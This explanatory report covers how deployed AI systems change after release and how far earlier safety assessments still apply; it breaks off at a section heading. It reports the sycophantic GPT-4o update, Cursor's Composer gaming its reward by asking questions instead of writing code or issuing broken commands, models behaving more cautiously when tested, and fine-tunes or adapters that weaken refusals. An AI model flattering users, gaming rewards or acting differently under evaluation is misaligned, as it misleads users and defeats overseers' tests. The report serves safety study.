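# How AI systems change after deployment, and what a safety assessment of them still covers

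## What is assessed: model, system, version and the assumption that they stay fixed

Companies that build AI systems test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before release, and in some countries a government institute also tests the most capable ones. The results describe one version of a system at the time of testing. The system keeps changing after release, as the company trains a new version, adds documents for it to consult, or lets it save notes about each user. Researchers are also working on systems that adjust themselves during use. When a system changes, developers, customers and regulators have to work out how much of the original assessment still applies and whether it needs repeating.

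What a safety assessment still covers after deployment depends first on what was assessed. People use "model", "system" and "version" loosely, and a result that holds for one may not hold for the others.

### Model, system and configuration

Nearly all AI models today are neural networks, which are large webs of simple, connected calculating units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, which is set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, divides training into two main stages. During pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model with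 methods that include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data (radiological images, say), and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a checker can confirm as correct. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes largely from this later stage. The weights ordinarily stay fixed when someone uses the model, which engineers call inference.

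Ordinary users deal with an AI system, never with a model's bare weights. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers, and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan ahead and use tools. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats the model as the part of the system that draws inferences from inputs. The system adds an interface to the outside world and whatever connects the pieces. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires a model to have further components, such as a user interface, before it counts as a system.

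A system's configuration is the full list of its components, each in a stated version. With that list, the system's behaviour fits on one line:

y ~ p(y | x, configuration)

The input x is everything in the current session so far, y is the output, and p gives the probability of each possible output. The sign "~" means "is drawn from". The configuration has eight entries.

| Component | What it is |
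|---|---|
| Base weights | The numbers that training sets |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour and that an operator can load or remove |
| Prompt | Standing instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's text |
| Retrieval index | A searchable store of documents from which the system takes passages to answer with |
| Memory | Information that the system saves in one session and uses in later ones |
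| Tools | Software that the model can operate, such as a web browser |
| Filters | Classifiers that check inputs or outputs and block some of them |
| Routing | The serving software that decides which model handles a request, and runs it |

Changing any one entry can change p, even if the other seven stay the same. A test result for a set of weights behind a filter therefore does not count as a result for the same weights without the filter.

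Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues use similar notation in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They write the output as a draw from p(· | z, x), where z is the system's whole internal state after a given turn of a given session, and they define a frozen system as one whose z stays at its starting value. Their z includes the earlier turns of the conversation, which the line above counts as part of x. This is only a difference in notation, but counting earlier turns as part of x distinguishes a system whose parts have changed from one with the same parts that has read something new, two cases that people often confuse.

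A language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The serving software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Frozen weights fix these probabilities, but the answer can still vary. The same request to the same configuration can be refused once and answered in full the next time, so two different answers do not prove that the system has changed.

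A safety test measures how often a system gives harmful answers. If evaluators send n independent requests to a fixed configuration that answers harmfully with probability q, the chance that they see no harmful answer is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when q exceeds roughly 3/n. A clean run of 1,000 tests is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a system that passed every test and never changed would give about 3,000 harmful answers over a million similar requests.

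### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a saved state of a model that doesn't change and has its own identifier. An alias is a name that the developer can move from one snapshot to another. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic's page for programmers who use its Claude models, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest snapshot of that version. Anthropic dropped the dates from the next generation's names, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like one of the old aliases but identifies a single snapshot, whose weights Anthropic has committed not to update.

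OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), a dated list of changes to the company's programming interface, records many changes to aliases, which are model names that OpenAI can point at different models over time. On 13 January, OpenAI pointed the alias gpt-realtime-mini at a snapshot from December 2025, and customers who wanted the previous snapshot had to specify its October date in their requests. The alias chat-latest follows whatever model ChatGPT's paying users currently get, and OpenAI repointed it on 6 August and again on 7 October. A program that requests chat-latest may therefore have reached one model in September and another in November, even if nobody changed its code.

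The assessed artifact is the exact thing to which an assessment's evidence applies. Only a snapshot identifier can identify its weights, and even that covers only part of the configuration. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a fixed snapshot can all change, and that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

### Safety evaluations and safety cases

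A safety evaluation tests what a system can do, such as help with chemical synthesis, and what it tends to do, such as be honest or refuse certain requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues call these, respectively, capabilities and propensities. Evaluators use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks; red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour; and trials in which the system acts as an agent on longer tasks.

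Concluding that a system is safe enough requires an argument as well as scores. Nuclear power and aviation have long made such arguments in the form of safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It has four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the argument is valid).

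Buhl and colleagues illustrate the level of detail with a sketch of a safety case for an imaginary model. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope specifies the size of the network, the computation spent on training, who has access (anyone with a free account) and the safeguards, which include an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The argument is that the system could not cause harm on that scale even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities (an "inability argument"). Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound. They also acknowledge that critics in other industries think safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

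AI developers have not yet reached that standard. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. It called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

### From test results to a claim about the deployed system

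For most large language models, the developer trains the model, freezes its weights, evaluates the frozen model and then deploys it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that the freezing step is easy to miss, and illustrates it with an imaginary coding assistant. People use the frozen assistant for months while the developer collects their feedback. The developer then trains a second version on that feedback, freezes it, evaluates it and releases it, so neither version learns while people are using it.

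Developers also have technical reasons to keep a deployed model fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers don't retrain for every new fact. Smaller updates to a running model have a different problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks damages performance on old ones. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason current language models are largely static. It also warns that if researchers overcome the problem, a model that passed its tests could drift into unsafe behaviour because malicious users feed it bad data or because further learning weakens its safety training.

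Freezing the configuration gives evaluators a fixed object to test, but does not by itself show that their results apply to the product. Evaluators measure how often the tested configuration produces harmful outputs, averaged over their test inputs. The public wants to know how often the configuration served to a given user at a given time produces harmful outputs, averaged over the inputs people really send. The first figure can stand in for the second if four premises hold, three about the configuration and one about the inputs.

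Identity is the premise that the developer releases what the evaluators tested. Developers sometimes relax it on purpose. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, evaluators test the snapshot due for release and also others, including some that lack the training that makes a model refuse and are not intended for release. If a version that refuses nothing cannot do a dangerous task, the more restrained version probably cannot either. Such a test provides evidence about capability, but it does not show how reliably the released version refuses. Outsiders mostly have to take identity on trust, since developers publish little that would let anyone check it.

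The second premise, constancy, is that the configuration stays the same until the developer declares a new version. If so, an evaluation remains valid until the next release. Between releases, developers keep the weights fixed more reliably than the rest of the system. In September 2026, OpenAI repaired a fault in how two of its models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, processed images. The models kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers who worked with images to rerun their evaluations. It had made a similar repair to GPT-5.4 in March and told customers they did not need to do anything. OpenAI disclosed both repairs, but a customer who watched only for new version names would have missed them.

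Sameness means that every user gets the same system. Memory undermines it most obviously, because a system that saves notes about its users has a different configuration for each of them. Safeguards can also differ between users. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it added a monitor that looks for signs of misalignment while the model works as an agent, and that can stop a conversation for review. The monitor runs on supported requests through one of the company's programming interfaces, so two customers can use identical weights, one with the safeguard and one without it. Pacchiardi and colleagues call constancy and sameness together "temporal and user invariance", and argue that current evaluation practice relies on both while both are eroding.

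Coverage is the assumption that the tests included the conditions the system meets in use. Freezing the system does not ensure this. Tests made of single questions leave out long conversations, in which a model's refusals can weaken. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a model could come to recognise formal, systematic questioning and behave more cautiously than in casual use, so the evaluation would measure only how the model behaves when evaluated. Coverage is always partial for a system open to the whole public.

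Monitoring after release helps, but it also assumes that the system stays fixed, because developers calibrate their monitors on the released snapshot. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. If the system has kept learning, the monitor may flag inputs that the system now handles correctly and miss faults that did not exist when the developer set up the monitor.

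### Changed artifacts and expired evidence

The evidence behind an assessment can remain valid after the assessed artifact changes, or go out of date even if the artifact stays the same. The hypothetical safety case from Buhl and colleagues illustrates both, because its scope includes a margin for improvement. The developer assumes that the model will become more capable than it was when tested, and argues that it would still fall short of the dangerous thresholds. The margin covers a year of expected progress in prompting and scaffolding, plus additional training of up to 10% of the computation used for pre-training. Once the model exceeds this margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

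Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model after six months, using 1% of the pre-training computation. The weights, and so the artifact, have changed, but the evidence still holds because the argument allowed for more training than this. It holds only because the argument was one from inability. If the case had rested on the model's refusals, a small amount of fine-tuning might have undone it. Computation is also a rough measure of what training adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples produced by a stronger model, using far less computation than a 10% margin would allow. A margin measured in computation therefore protects better against ordinary further training than against a small amount of well-targeted training.

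Now suppose the developer changes nothing for thirteen months, so the system's configuration is the same as on the day of the tests. Meanwhile, outsiders have found better prompts and built better scaffolding around the model, and can get it to do more than the evaluators could. The case was valid for one year, so it has expired. The change in x also changes what the tests cover.

Robots and other machines that act in the physical world constantly face the second problem, because their surroundings change whether or not their software does. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, accepts that engineers can test a fixed policy (the rule by which such a system picks its actions) very thoroughly and catalogue its failures in advance. But it argues that the policy will either degrade unsafely as conditions shift or need human intervention, and concludes that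 fixed policies are not a viably safer choice than systems that keep learning. The argument about shifting conditions is persuasive, but it does not establish the conclusion. Evidence about a fixed system does go out of date, but that does not show that evidence about a learning system lasts longer, especially since the learning system's own behaviour changes too.

Engineers therefore need to treat repairing a system and repairing its safety argument as separate jobs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns systems that plan with a learned simulation of their environment, separates three tasks after deployment: monitoring, which detects a mismatch between the system and its surroundings; adaptation, which changes the system; and "assurance renewal", which determines whether the earlier safety claim still applies to the changed system. A successful adaptation is not evidence that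 the system is still safe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds a procedure for each update. Engineers identify which estimates and assumptions the update affects, use these to work out which safety checks to repeat, and run those checks on the updated policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback. OpenAI's advice after the image repair followed the same logic on a small scale, recommending new tests only for work that involved images.

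### Seven forms of change

The ways in which a deployed system changes differ in which part of p(y | x, configuration) they touch.

- In periodic retraining, the developer trains a new version offline and releases it as a separate step, with new base weights.
- An online weight update changes the weights of a system in service, driven by the system's own use.
- An operator who swaps an adapter loads, removes or replaces the small set of added weights and leaves the base weights alone.
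- A retrieval update adds, edits or deletes documents in the index, so that the same weights answer from different passages.
- Persistent memory accumulates as the system saves information in one session and uses it in later ones, often separately for each user.
- In-context learning leaves the whole configuration as it was, and the text of the current session, which is part of x, alters the behaviour.
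- Test-time training updates some of the weights while the system is answering, usually for a single input or session.

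## Periodic retraining and online weight updates

Periodic retraining and online weight updates both change a model's weights, and they use the same arithmetic. The training algorithm first measures how badly the network does on a batch of data, as a single number known as the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Each weight then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

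new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

A training step subtracts the gradient times the step size from each weight, so a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.48. Training repeats this step many times. Reinforcement learning follows the same rule but adds instead of subtracting, because it raises a reward rather than lowering a loss.

A safety assessment depends on whether new weights can be tested before they go into service. In periodic retraining, the developer trains a copy of the model while people keep using the old version. When training stops, the copy is a candidate that evaluators can test and the developer can discard before anyone uses it. In an online weight update, the new weights go straight into service. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a version of its hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever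 a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, the assistant's weights differ from the ones evaluators tested, and nobody has had a candidate to examine along the way.

The usual term for these changes, "continual learning", is used whether or not the model's weights change. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines it, for systems that act as agents, as using experience to update the model's weights, the information stored around the model, or both. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely treats it as a problem of managing context. A product advertised as learning continually may therefore have weights that never change.

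### Catastrophic forgetting

The update rule also explains catastrophic forgetting, which makes developers wary of updating a running model. The gradient comes only from the current batch of data. Suppose a model already refuses requests for weapons instructions, with a loss L_old on that task, and now trains on something else, with a loss L_new. One small step changes the old loss by roughly

change in L_old ≈ − step size × (gradient of L_old · gradient of L_new)

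The dot product multiplies the gradients of the old and new tasks weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, training on the new task also improves the old skill. If it is negative, the old skill gets worse, and nothing corrects this because the algorithm never computes the loss on the old task (L_old). Over many steps the damage can become severe. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and cites more recent evidence that larger language models forget more.

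The remedies all trade stability against plasticity, the ability to learn new things. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Huawei and two Chinese universities, sorts them into four groups. Developers can mix old examples into the new data (replay), penalise changes to weights that matter for old skills, give each new task its own weights, or restrict the direction of each weight update. Replay is among the most common. It puts L_old back into the gradient. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* tested replay on Llama-family models, with 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) in each of several languages. Both replay and gradient alignment, which favours updates that help on both old and new data, let the models learn without forgetting.

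The replay results are good evidence about languages but weaker evidence about safety. Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, which protects the skills those examples exercise. If the mix contains no dangerous requests, replay doesn't protect the model's tendency to refuse them.

### Who updates weights from use

No leading developer appears to update the weights of a general-purpose model directly from everyday use. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that none had released a model that learns this way as of December 2025. *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article in Transformer, likewise says that telling a chatbot it did well has no effect on its weights.

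In late November 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) still described large language models as normally trained and then frozen. The article discusses an experiment by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights found and repaired a fault in its own network. Downes thought their paper might prove to be a turning point, but the result comes from a laboratory.

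Leading developers train their models on data from users, but only offline. The closest thing to an exception is Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on the suggestions that users accept and reject.

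Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance to be at least 25%. The training method requires data on the current model's suggestions, but after one update the existing data come from the previous model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users to collect data for the next step, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain mention no evaluation between an update and its rollout.

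The version that Cursor made its default in September 2025 offered 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, a more powerful model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and runs automated tests on the new version. It deploys that version if it has not got significantly worse. In a comparison on live users, edits by the retrained Composer 1.5 were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied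 replies fell by 3.13%.

Composer falls between periodic retraining and online weight updates. Cursor can test and reject each version, as in periodic retraining, but the whole cycle takes only a few hours. The tests missed some problems. Composer learned to avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a question instead of writing any, and the share of responses that contained edits began to fall. Cursor found this by monitoring the live system and changed the reward. Earlier, Composer had learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding examples with broken commands from training.

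### CLaaS, an online update without a gate

In June 2026, Fallah and colleagues built CLaaS ("continual learning as a service"), a system that updates a deployed model without first creating a separate candidate version. It runs two processes side by side. One serves the model and saves each conversation, with a score, in a buffer. The other trains an adapter on random batches from the buffer and loads the updated adapter into the running server, leaving the base weights fixed. The published algorithm contains no test between a gradient step and the next conversation.

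In the experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to follow complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. The defender faced 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and the researchers repeated the experiment nine times. They compared several training methods with in-context learning, in which the model sees examples from earlier scenarios but its weights don't change.

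| Method | Final success rate | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting (points lost on earlier groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% | – | – |
| In-context learning | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 |
| Weight updates, PPO | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 |
| Weight updates, self-distillation | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 |

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and self-distillation also uses written feedback. In-context learning did no better than leaving the model unchanged, while the best weight-update method tripled the model's score. This result is a strong reason to expect developers to want online updates, particularly against attackers who change their methods.

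The results are weaker evidence about safety, because Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind. A model that had become worse at arithmetic, or more willing to help with a crime, could have had the same scores. An earlier assessment of Qwen3-8B would not cover the model after the hundredth scenario, even though the model had become much better at following its instructions.

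### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Having a candidate version to test before release helps only if somebody checks it for the right faults. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

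OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a longer account. The company had been retraining GPT-4o regularly and had released five major updates in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small adjustments separately, combined them and evaluated the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

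The combined version then went through OpenAI's review. The automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

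By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Because OpenAI retrained the model in separate steps, it had an intact earlier version to return to. But evidence about the old version did not automatically apply to the new weights. OpenAI had to establish whether it did, and its tests did not cover the behaviour that had changed. The company has since concluded that no launch is "small". It has promised to include sycophancy in its pre-release tests and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release.

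### Many small updates

Strictly, any change to the weights produces a new artifact, which is a hard standard to apply to a system that changes every few hours. No developer will repeat a full assessment after every gradient step, and it would be absurd to insist on one for a single step. But the same reasoning applies to every later step, so the last model may have little in common with the first even though no single update seemed large enough to require a new assessment.

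Suppose a model handles 90% of a set of safety questions correctly, and the developer approves any update that scores no more than one percentage point below the previous version. Ten updates could each pass and together lower the score to 80%, which would take 50 hours at Composer's pace of one update every five hours.

A stricter limit doesn't solve this, because tests are imprecise. With 1,000 questions and a true score of 90%, chance alone shifts the result by about one point either way. A loss of 0.05 points per update would be too small to detect between consecutive versions, but it would add up to ten points after 200 updates, or six weeks. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the accumulated loss. Repeated testing also increases the chance of error. If a test wrongly passes a bad update 5% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong pass in ten independent tries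 is 40%.

In drug trials, medical statisticians use the term "bio-creep" for the slow decline in the standard of treatment when each new drug is shown to be "not much worse" than the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether the same decline would affect diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had just proposed letting manufacturers update such software under a plan approved in advance.

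In one simulation, a manufacturer keeps submitting new versions of an algorithm that is scored on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update is acceptable if it improves one score and lowers the other by less than five points. The manufacturer exploits this rule by making each version 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which score it lowers. Every update meets the rule, but after every two updates both scores are 1.25 points lower.

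| Approval rule | Final sensitivity | Final specificity | Average number of updates approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve no updates | 78.8% | 78.7% | 0 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 71.9% | 8.9 |
| Compare with the original only | 77.9% | 77.8% | 1.2 |
| Compare with all approved versions, with a cap on total errors | 77.8% | 78.1% | 1.0 |

Comparison with the original alone, which looks sufficient here, failed in another simulation where the submissions first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The original was poor, so almost any version could beat it, and the manufacturer could lose much of its earlier improvement and still win approval. Both scores ended at 74.9%, against 79.9% for comparison with all approved versions. Comparison with the last approved version did well this time, at 80.1%. To work in both cases, an approval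 rule has to compare submissions with the best earlier versions as well as the original.

Such caution slows good updates. When every submission was a large improvement, the strict rule averaged 75.3% over the whole period, while comparison with the last version averaged 77.0%. Feng and colleagues also found that their own rules could not limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested a full review by experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

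The guarantees of these approval rules hold only if patients and data stay much the same. In a simulation where the ranking of versions kept changing, a strict rule approved updates that looked better only for a while. Final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for the original version left unchanged. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), examines how to design approval rules for shifting data. Such rules are harder to apply to language models, because nobody has a complete list of measures for a chatbot, whereas sensitivity and specificity are agreed measures for a diagnostic test. OpenAI wasn't measuring sycophancy in April 2025, so it could have compared the new GPT-4o with every earlier version and still missed the new version's sycophancy.

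### Cutting online updates into checkpoints

Defenders of online updating reasonably reply that a developer can save the weights at intervals, give each saved state an identifier, test it, and serve only the ones that pass. The served weights stay fixed between checkpoints, so evaluators again have a definite version to test, and users get the version that passed. Cursor already does this with Composer. Fallah and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every 20 scenarios, though only to measure progress. Jiang and colleagues recommend the same approach for industrial language models, with release decisions based on the risk that the new version is worse, a way to return to the previous version, and a log of what changed and who approved it. They examined more than 20 such models and found that companies rarely combine these practices into a reusable routine.

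While evaluators test a checkpoint, users keep generating data with the older version. The longer testing takes, the less those data reflect the model being trained, which can make training worse. Cursor gives this as its reason for keeping the cycle short, and warns that stale data make it easier to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps. In CLaaS, reusing old conversations improved one training algorithm for up to 25 updates and destabilised it beyond that. Self-distillation tolerated 50, so a better algorithm can give evaluators more time.

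A five-hour update cycle is unlikely to leave enough time for a thorough assessment. If an assessment takes two weeks, the system will have produced 67 further checkpoints by the end. Any tests that fit into the cycle have to be automated, so they leave out the kind of human judgement that came closest to catching the GPT-4o problem. Delaying updates for testing is also risky when they are a defence, because a model that is learning to resist a new attack stays vulnerable until its next checkpoint passes.

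The number of checkpoints also grows if each customer's system learns separately. Wilf-Townsend points out that there could then be at least as many models as users, and a developer would have to test each one or argue that testing a sample is enough.

A workable compromise would probably follow Feng and colleagues, with quick automatic tests at every checkpoint, comparisons with a fixed set of earlier versions, and a full assessment from time to time. Their interval of a couple of years between full assessments would be too long for software that changes this fast, since Composer could go through about 3,500 versions in that time. Developers would do better to schedule each full assessment by how much the model has changed since the last one. They would need to measure that change in the model's behaviour, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on what a model does.

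## Adapters and customer fine-tunes: whether the base model's assessment covers them

Customers can also change a model by fine-tuning it on their own examples. A hospital might do this to get a model that handles clinical notes, or a software company to get one that writes in its house style. Some customers fine-tune through the developer's service. Others download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run and alter, and train it themselves. The developer assessed the base model, but the customer's users get a derivative with different weights.

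### Low-rank adaptation

Many customers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which produces a small adapter instead of a full set of new weights. A network stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. At each layer it multiplies a list of numbers x, which represents the text it is processing, by a matrix W. Full fine-tuning can change every number in W. LoRA leaves W alone, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

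W becomes W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. The customer has to train and store only these.

A model with 0.4% added may behave quite differently from the original. The percentage counts only the numbers that the customer trains, and the product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that can alter every entry of W. The rank limits the variety of the change, because A first reduces x to eight numbers, each measuring how far x points in a particular direction, and B then converts those eight numbers into a change in the output. The rank does not limit the size of the change, since doubling every number in B doubles it.

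Eight directions can be enough to change how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Suppose a network marks dangerous requests by a single direction a in its input, and a direction b in its output makes a refusal more likely. An adapter of rank 1 could then add c(a·x) to the output along b. The model would refuse dangerous requests more often if c were positive and less often if c were negative. Its answers to harmless requests would hardly change, because a·x is close to zero for them. Such an adapter needs 8,192 numbers, 0.05% as many as W contains.

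*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that safety training in real networks is concentrated in a few directions, but also a finding that safety and capability cannot be cleanly separated. Still, Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, built rank-1 adapters of this kind to strengthen refusals. On public fine-tunes of the small model Llama-3.2-1B, the adapter raised the average safety score by about 8.5 percentage points and had little effect on general ability.

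Customers use adapters because small additions can change a model's behaviour a lot. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, note that training less than 1% of a model's parameters typically brings large gains on the customer's task. Adapters this small can also have little effect. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained adapters amounting to 0.24% to 0.41% of model parameters on medical, legal and financial data. In the safety-trained models, the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, and by 10.3 points in the worst case.

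### Swapping and combining adapters

An operator can keep the adapter separate and compute Wx + B(Ax) for each request. One copy of the base model can then serve many customers, with a different adapter loaded for each. The operator can also merge the adapter by computing W + BA once and saving the result as new weights. A merged model looks like any other model, and its weights don't show which adapter went into it.

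Operators can also add several adapters to the same base model. Ten adapters allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations of one or more, and testing one combination per day would take almost three years. Operators can also add each adapter at any strength, which makes the number of possible combinations even larger.

*Palette* (2026), a method for relaxing refusals in chosen subject areas for authorised users, trains each adapter to have almost no effect outside its own area, so that an operator can combine several with little interference. If that works, testing each adapter alone reveals a good deal about how they behave in combination. Ordinary adapters are not trained this way. *LoRAtorio* (2025), a paper on image-generation models, warns that adapters with stronger effects can dominate a mixture.

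The merging itself can also go wrong. Paramkusham wanted to add a safety adapter at half strength to a subject adapter, which should give B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂ (leaving out scaling factors). An early version of the software combined the thin matrices first and multiplied them afterwards:

(B₁ + ½B₂)(A₁ + ½A₂) = B₁A₁ + ½B₁A₂ + ½B₂A₁ + ¼B₂A₂

The safety adapter ended up at a quarter of its strength, and the two middle terms combine halves of different adapters that nobody had trained to work together. A configuration listing only the base model and the adapters would be the same for the correct and faulty merges, so it also needs to record the merging method and the strengths.

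### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of everyday questions and answers that included no safety questions. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds, which determine chance details of training, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. The study produced 150 checkpoints. The researchers gave each one 440 unsafe requests and used an automated judge to count how many it fulfilled.

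In all four combinations of model and data, the fine-tuned model was substantially more harmful than its base, though how much more depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through one of the datasets, Llama fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. A customer who tests one fine-tune and then repeats the training with the same data and settings cannot assume that the first result still applies.

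Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. This did far less damage, and on one dataset the model was slightly safer after the first pass. The harm therefore seems to come from what is new in the data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

A year later, Vishnubhotla and colleagues, also at the National Research Council Canada, got more mixed results. They fine-tuned four models on five datasets with four LoRA settings each, and tested them with 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the training data and then fell. By the last pass, the two largest models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, a third was safer, and the smallest was more harmful on average.

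Some of these scores are unreliable. Models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for help with crimes. Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta built to detect harmful content, marked many of these answers as unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime. Even on models that still wrote normal sentences, Llama Guard and a judge that checked whether the model had complied led to different conclusions.

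Paramkusham found that the scoring software recognised refusals by phrases such as "I can't", typed with a straight apostrophe, and missed refusals in which the model had used a curly one. As a result, one model's measured rate of harmful compliance was several times too high, which looked like a collapse in safety.

These problems cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, but the result varies too much with the model, the data and the random seed to predict for a particular customer.

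### Medical fine-tunes and their base models

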